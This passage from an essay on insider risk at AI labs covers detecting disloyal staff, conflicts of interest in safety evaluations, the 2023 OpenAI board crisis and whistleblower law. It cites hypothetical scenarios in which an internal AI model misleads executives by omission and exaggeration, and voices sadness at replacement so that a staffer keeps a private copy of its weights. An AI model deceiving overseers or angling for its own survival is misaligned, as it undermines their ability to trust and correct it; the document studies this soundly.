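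Error rates are hard to measure because real companies have few known traitors to test on. One solution is to add invented crimes to real data. In tests published in 2013, a team from the contractor SAIC and several universities used activity records from about 5,500 employees of a real company, into which a separate group had inserted fictional thefts and sabotage. The best result was 0.979, on the same scale as the 0.90 that the National Research Council assigned to its hypothetical polygraph. That is a strong result, but the system scored every employee every day. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of those daily records, analysts would get about 55 false alerts a day.

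Other researchers use artificial data. Carnegie Mellon University has produced sets of fictitious office records, one of which has 4,000 employees and five malicious insiders. In a 2017 test of neural networks on that set, the malicious activity scored, on average, as more unusual than 95.5% of all activity. On a typical day, an analyst checking employees from most to least unusual would look at roughly 180 people before reaching the right one. Real employees also do more unusual things than simulated ones, such as working through the night before a deadline, changing teams, or copying folders to make their own backups.

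MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes a more realistic experiment. In 2021 MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, asked 150 employees to search for, collect and send out sensitive information on a live corporate network without getting caught. Three groups did the same task with different intentions, one of them innocent. This is the right comparison for a lab, where honest researchers routinely move large files and the software has to distinguish them from thieves. However, the experiment can't provide a realistic false alarm rate, because it had a far higher proportion of people acting as thieves than a real office has of actual thieves. The participants also weren't risking their careers, as real thieves would be.

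The 2013 and 2017 tests predate today's language models, so they are weak evidence of how well a lab could do now. A current model can read an alert alongside an engineer's messages, calendar and code, and might find that she copied a folder because her manager had asked her to. Reducing such false alarms would help more than raising the detection rate, as the example of the 5,000 staff showed. But an insider who knows how the model works could write a plausible message in advance to mislead it into dismissing an alert.

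AI may be more useful after an incident has been discovered. Staff found the recorder in OpenAI's conference room, and OpenAI says its models then helped trace it to Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty. Investigators who have a device, a room and a date can check who was there, which is much easier than working out which of several thousand employees might be disloyal.

### What colleagues notice

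In the study by Jaros and colleagues, 21 of the 83 offenders told someone other than an accomplice or handler about what they were doing, most often a friend or colleague. In 32 cases somebody noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. Twenty of the offenders had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion or refused leave, that contributed to their decision to offend.

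A manager can act on this kind of information without accusing anyone of spying, for instance by handling a demotion carefully or asking an unhappy engineer what is wrong. But many loyal people are unhappy after a demotion, and the study includes only offenders. Using unhappiness as a test of loyalty would produce far more false alarms than the check in the 5,000-person example.

Reports of outside approaches are more specific. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes a 2020 experiment in which psychologists sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-size company near Washington. The messages, modeled on ones real adversaries had used, came from an invented recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. Each of the three messages went further than the last. No more than 39% of the employees reported them.

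MITRE's own staff did worse when the approach was real. In March 2022 a foreign talent programme sent recruitment emails to 57 of them, and only three told the security team, according to MITRE (2023). Others said they had deleted the email, ignored it or never seen it. Most people treat unwanted email this way, and it isn't a sign of disloyalty. Zhao, who reported her recruiter the same day, was unusually conscientious.

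Even if each employee is unlikely to report an approach from a foreign service, the lab can still learn of the recruitment effort if the service contacts several people. If it approaches five employees and each independently has a 39% chance of reporting it, there is a 92% chance that the lab hears from at least one. At the rate in the 2022 case, about 5%, the chance is only 24%. A recruiter can avoid this added risk by approaching only one employee, but then he has to choose the right person the first time.

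### Does vetting deter?

People who favour vetting can accept most of this and reply that it has other purposes besides catching spies. Someone who expects to be checked may never start spying. A lab that learns about an employee's debts can help her before an outsider offers her money for information. Regular interviews also remind staff to report suspicious contacts, such as a consultant who keeps asking about their work.

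Hanssen's case supports the first of these claims. He told investigators that if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, "I would never have done it". He thought a proper financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other measure the FBI could have used. He was depositing some of his payments from Moscow in an ordinary savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

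His behaviour partly supports his claim that his employer's weak security was to blame, though a convicted spy isn't the best witness on that point. He broke off contact in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing and the FBI and CIA were starting a new hunt for spies, which he knew about. He said he stopped out of guilt, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General doubted this. But in 1993 he approached a Russian officer in a garage and told him he was an FBI agent. He went back to spying in 1999, when he was deep in debt, partly because he had discovered the investigation of the CIA officer and found it exciting. A financial check might have deterred him then, but it is harder to believe that anything would have in 1993.

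The evidence beyond the Hanssen case is limited. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably deters some people and prompts others to confess, but it based this on field reports and indirect research. Ames spied even though he knew that the CIA used polygraphs. The Council also noted that the effect depends on people believing in the test, whether or not it is accurate. But managers who share that belief may stop looking closely at anyone who has passed.

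In Herbig's data, 37% of spies who began before 1980 spied for five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began in 1990 or later. This drop may not mean that security has improved. The data end in 2015, so anyone who began after 2010 had no time to reach five years, and the most successful recent spies may still be at work.

Checks can also change how people spy without stopping them. Montes, for example, memorised documents instead of taking them out of the building. Forcing spies to rely on memory would still help a lab protect its model weights, because nobody can memorise those.

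Deterrence is hard to measure because the people it works on leave no record. It also makes a programme look worse while making the lab safer. If the prospect of checks deterred two of the five disloyal employees in the 5,000-person lab, the share of flagged employees who were disloyal would fall from 1.6% to less than 1%. Reporting is easier to study. A lab could copy MITRE's experiment by sending its own staff messages from an invented recruiter, before and after promising that nobody would lose their job for coming forward, and counting how many told the security team each time.

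## How loyalty to a company, a cause or a model affects safety decisions

An evaluator may own $10 million of her company's shares, have most of her friends on the product team and badly want to beat Google. A background check would find nothing wrong with her, but all three give her a motive to conclude that the company's next model is safe. If she underrates a danger, the harm could be as great as if a foreign intelligence service had told her to. Ana Montes's superiors praised her reports on Cuba while she was spying for its government, and a lab's executives might find it just as hard to notice that money or friendship had slanted a safety report.

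### How a warning gets lost

Suppose a lab plans to release a model that can help someone make a pathogen. Staff have to choose tests that reveal the danger, interpret the results correctly and compare them with a sensible threshold. Then someone has to pass the warning up to senior managers, and whoever approves the release has to act on it.

Drug trials show how much results can depend on test design. In 2006 the psychiatrist Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the trials with a company sponsor, the sponsor's drug did better, though the drugs couldn't all be better than each other. The reviewers pointed to design choices such as the dose of the rival drug. An AI evaluator makes similar choices when deciding how long to test a model and which tools to give it.

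People can also misread accurate results. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a hypothetical research director who cuts the budget of a promising safety method after a disappointing experiment. The lab's internal AI model told him only true things about the experiment but left out that the problem could be fixed. A human colleague who preferred another project could do the same.

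A threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" leaves room for argument, especially if staff define it after seeing the results. A manager who reports those results to senior staff may change "we couldn't rule this out" to "we found no evidence".

Before a release, the launch date can determine how much safety testing a company considers enough. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to OpenAI about a *Washington Post* report in which employees said the company had "squeezed" its safety tests of GPT-4o to launch in May 2024. OpenAI told the newspaper that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

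Small biases at each step add up. As a hypothetical example, suppose a true warning has a 95% chance of surviving each of the five steps. It then has a 77% chance of surviving them all (0.95⁵). If loyalty to the company lowers the chance at each step to 85%, the overall chance falls to 44%. Bias can also exaggerate risk. An evaluator who wants to stop a release can choose unrealistically harsh tests and treat every ambiguous answer as a sign of danger.

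### Shares, careers and friends

Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, acknowledged in court in May 2026 that his shares in the company were worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). If a delayed release cut the company's value by 10%, someone with that stake would lose more than $1 million on paper. His stake isn't unusual, since the roughly 600 current and former employees who reportedly sold shares in October 2025 received about $11 million each on average.

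Career concerns can also affect safety decisions. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the team. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. OpenAI may have had good reasons to reorganise, but her remaining colleagues could still draw conclusions about which kinds of work lead to promotion.

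Some people at different AI companies are friends. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 podcast interview, that the same few people at parties run the models at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator in this circle may know the people whose launch she would delay.

The wish to beat rivals is harder to separate from a concern for safety. Levy and colleagues point out that even a cautious lab may give in to competitive pressure, particularly when someone argues that keeping up is necessary for safety in the long run. In another of their invented scenarios, the chief executive of such a lab cuts the testing of her own model because she believes the lab's main competitor is about to make a major breakthrough and fears falling behind for good. The competitor turns out to be months behind. Her AI adviser had overstated the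 threat, but an ambitious human strategy team could have made the same mistake.

Experiments suggest that conflicts of interest distort even honest judgements. In 2002 Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described a test in which 139 professional auditors judged whether ambiguous accounts followed the rules. Half imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and half that another business had. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounts. In a later experiment, Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman found that people's private judgements favoured the side they had represented, even when the researchers paid them to be accurate.

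Declaring a financial interest may not make advice more reliable. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported on a game in which advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins. When advisers earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high guesses, they suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not by enough. A lab that asks evaluators to declare their shares and changes nothing else could therefore end up with worse advice. It might do better to pay them mostly in cash rather than shares.

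Judging coins in a jar is very different from making a decision about pathogens, and evaluators care about more than money. But financial interests are far more common than foreign recruitment. If one employee in 1,000 is disloyal, a release team of 20 has about a 2% chance of including one, while probably all 20 own shares. A lab still can't ignore foreign recruitment, because a foreign service could do more deliberate damage by telling its recruit exactly which result to hide. For an ordinary release, though, the company's own interests are the more likely source of bias.

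### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said in its announcement that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). The directors who removed him were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders who held no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

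By the end of the following Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft had promised all of them jobs, so they risked little by threatening to leave. They also had money at stake, because investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But the directors had explained very little about their decision, and many people who signed may simply have trusted Altman or wanted to save the place where they worked.

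The letter reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* accused the directors of telling managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". To employees this sounded like betrayal. But the charity that controlled OpenAI existed to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, so a director could believe that the mission came before the company without being disloyal to the organisation she served.

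Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed that he had earlier written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he backed Altman's reinstatement to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). He put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Owning shares hadn't stopped him from writing the memo, and he gave attachment to the company as his reason for backing down.

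The board agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November, four days after firing him. A committee of the new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm concluded that the old board's statement had described its reasons accurately. It attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers but in a hurry and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

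At the trial, former directors Toner and McCauley testified about Altman's conduct. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, and McCauley said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he told it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him, said he told different people opposite things. Altman blamed misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board". KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't establish whose account of the firing was right.

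A dispute over trust can still affect safety. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert witness paid by Musk's side, said that if this was true, no board could accept it, even if the model proved safe. Directors can't oversee a release if they can't rely on what they are told about safety reviews. The episode also suggests that a formal power to stop a company may be of little use if nearly everyone who works there is ready to leave.

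### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company or saying that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's reports that two people had only seven days to decide whether to sign. When another person declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his shares and said it could prevent him from selling them. For someone whose wealth was mostly in OpenAI shares, this could have been nearly as bad as losing them.

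Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he should have. The company dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release employees whose agreements also included a promise by the company not to criticise them.

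OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but it could still keep people quiet. Former safety staff know which tests a company skipped and which warnings its managers ignored, and they no longer have a job there to protect. The agreements gave them a new financial reason to say nothing. That July, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to investigate. They alleged that OpenAI's contracts also discouraged staff from talking to federal officials.

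### Effective altruism and outside evaluators

Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder close to it, and McCauley had been on the board of one of the movement's main charities. After they helped remove Altman, Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' effective altruism.

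Critics' concerns extend beyond one board to safety researchers and outside evaluators. Many of them have the same funders, friends and forecasts, so they may all overrate the same danger without noticing. Their organisations may also find it easier to raise money if AI looks frightening. An outside evaluator who concluded that a model was harmless could disappoint her donors, much as an evaluator at a lab could disappoint the company's shareholders by concluding that it was dangerous.

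Defenders reply that such ties make people more independent of the labs. An evaluator whose salary and reputation come from elsewhere can give a company bad news without losing her job. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, says it takes no payment from the labs for its evaluations, though they give it free access to their models.

In a paper from October 2023, Toner and her co-authors compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back a similar product. Altman objected that the paper could harm OpenAI. Critics can say that a director shouldn't praise a competitor in public, while defenders can say that the charity needed directors willing to criticise its business.

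The evidence that the cause drove the firing is weak. WilmerHale's summary rules out safety and the pace of development as the board's reasons, although the firm worked for the new board and relied partly on what people told it. Fortune (2023) cited anonymous sources who said Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how quickly to sell AI products and how to limit the harm they might do, but people can disagree about these things without belonging to a movement.

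A tie to effective altruism is also a poor predictor of which way someone will lean. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the movement's largest donors, was an early investor in Anthropic, so some people in the movement have reasons to want a lab to succeed. Aschenbrenner once worked at a foundation funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, then another leading donor. He told Patel that the two fell out after he called some of Bankman-Fried's favourite biosecurity grants poor value.

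If labs excluded everyone with such ties, many of the remaining candidates would hold shares. Labs might do better to pair evaluators who expect opposite results. The evaluators could agree in advance which results would count as dangerous, then ask a third person to score the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### Attachment to an AI model

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing the company's LaMDA chatbot for discriminatory language when he came to believe it was sentient. In 2022 he published conversations with it and said he had introduced it to a lawyer. Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. He put what he saw as LaMDA's interests ahead of Google's, though he didn't take the model's weights.

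In a more serious fictional scenario by Levy and colleagues, the co-founder who leads security at a frontier lab secretly comes to depend on an internal model for emotional support. The model tells him it is sad that a newer version will probably replace it, and he decides to keep a private copy. The lab requires a second person to approve the transfer, and a colleague agrees because the co-founder is known for being strict about security. The lab later finds that the model has dangerous goals and retires it, but his copy survives.

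The co-founder wants no money and serves no foreign state, so vetting would reveal little. Two-person approval fails because the second approver judges him instead of his request. This is a particular risk with senior security staff, who need a good reputation to do their jobs.

Levy and colleagues showed this scenario and four others to eight researchers who study how people might lose control of AI. The median rating was "realistic" or "very realistic" for four of the five, but the researchers disagreed widely about which carried the most risk. A realistic scenario may still be very rare, and no lab has reported a theft of this kind. Labs can also weaken the motive. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so an employee who fears that such a model will be deleted has less reason to steal it.

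### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Before he published *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control models smarter than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or training methods. He told Patel that he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, most of whom found it helpful.

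Early that year, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, reports that executives told the staff in April but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either. They thought the hacker was not working for any foreign state, so they did not treat the breach as a national security matter.

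Aschenbrenner says that a major security incident prompted him to send his memo to members of the board, and that human resources then gave him a formal warning. He says they told him that worrying about Chinese Communist Party espionage was racist and unconstructive. Directors need to hear about weak security, and a memo about a government's spies doesn't accuse anyone on the basis of nationality, though a manager could reasonably fear that talk of Chinese spies would lead to suspicion of Chinese colleagues.

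OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. By his account, the official reason was that he had sent three outside researchers a document with ideas about safety. When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He says he had removed the sensitive details and that colleagues often shared such documents. He also says the company told him that the warning over the memo was a major reason for firing him. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said the company appreciated his concerns but that raising them "did not lead to his separation".

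No public document settles the disagreement. Aschenbrenner concedes that he was sometimes undiplomatic and that the company had no duty to keep him. He also turned down nearly $1 million in shares because he would have had to sign an exit agreement, which suggests he wasn't telling his story for money.

He says that before he was dismissed, a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company, what he had done during the board dispute, and what he thought about government involvement in AI. He was one of the few employees who hadn't signed the letter supporting Altman. He told Patel that the letter hadn't called for an independent board, although it did ask for two new independent directors. If his account is right, the company was investigating his opinions as well as the leak.

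### Telling whistleblowing from betrayal

An employee who reports a danger and one who sells a secret may both copy a document and hide the copying from a manager. Four questions help to tell them apart: who received the information, what it contained, why the employee passed it on, and what harm could follow.

| Disclosure | Recipient | Content | Motive | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's memo | Members of the company's own board | Weak security | Fear of espionage, he says | Very little |
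| Aschenbrenner's planning document | Three outside researchers | Ideas about safety | Feedback, he says | Small on his account; OpenAI called it a leak |
| Complaint about OpenAI's contracts | A federal regulator | Limits on what staff may say | To free staff to report risks | Legal costs and embarrassment |
| Linwei Ding's uploads | His own account | Designs for chips and data centres | Private gain | Loss of trade secrets |
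| An invented engineer posts a model's weights online | Everyone | The weights | To prove that the model is dangerous | Possibly catastrophic, and permanent |

Motive is the least useful of the four. The hypothetical engineer means well but could do far more damage than Ding. A resentful employee may give a regulator an accurate report partly because she wants to hurt her boss. The recipient and the content are easier to check than motive and largely determine the harm.

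### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a similar approach. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, but doesn't have to prove it or show that her motives were pure. The law also forbids contracts that prevent these reports, so an exit agreement can't override it.

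Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk can arise from how a developer stores a model as well as from how it uses one. This would help someone with a warning like Aschenbrenner's, if they could explain how a theft might lead to harm on that scale.

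SB 53 counts only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents as covered employees, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other employees are protected when they report that the company has broken the law. But as Delaney and colleagues note, SB 53 requires a lab to follow its own safety plan without setting a minimum standard for that plan. A vague plan is hard to violate, so employees have less to report.

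Lawmakers also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. These protections therefore don't cover a contractor who tests models, even though the security team monitors her as an insider.

Labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the lab must give an employee who files one monthly updates and its officers and directors quarterly summaries. The lab doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

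There is no equivalent federal law. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors and employees, and protect reports of security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology. In January 2026, CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* described federal AI proposals as stalled, and in August Whistleblower Network News was still urging readers to demand that Congress pass the bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

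### Loyalty checks and dissent

The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, argued that OpenAI had treated almost any expression of concern as disloyalty. His evidence was mainly Aschenbrenner's own account, but the worry applies to any lab. If a lab checks loyalty to protect its safety decisions, employees who think the check covers their opinions of the chief executive will keep those opinions to themselves. An evaluator might then soften a warning because she fears how it will look in her file, which would make the lab's safety decisions worse.

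Security teams can reasonably argue that they can't ignore a leak just because the leaker has a safety complaint, since a thief could claim the same thing. A foreign intelligence service might also look for unhappy employees and offer to help them expose the company. And if every employee could decide which secrets the public deserved to know, a lab with thousands of staff would struggle to keep any.

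This reply justifies asking which files an employee copied, who received them and whether anyone paid her, but not what she thinks about government control of AI or whether she signed a letter. The lab could also deny the security team access to its anonymous reporting channel. Otherwise theft-detection software might identify whoever wrote a report, since an evaluator gathering evidence for a complaint may open many of the same files as a thief. The auditors who oversee the security staff could check that nobody had tried to identify the writer.

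In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff also told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent delay in training a model.

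The employees could be wrong, and the article doesn't name them. But those who own shares and want training to stop are arguing against their own financial interest, which makes their fears harder to dismiss. Outsiders also depend on employees more than usual, because few people outside a company can examine a model before its release.

SB 53 doesn't list journalists among the people to whom a covered employee may report, so it probably wouldn't protect her for talking to Mills. It would protect her if she used the internal channel, but summaries of those reports go to the company's officers and directors, and several employees told Mills that executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were. Employees who believe this have more reason to go to the attorney general or a federal agency, and a lab that calls them disloyal for doing so may be breaking the law.
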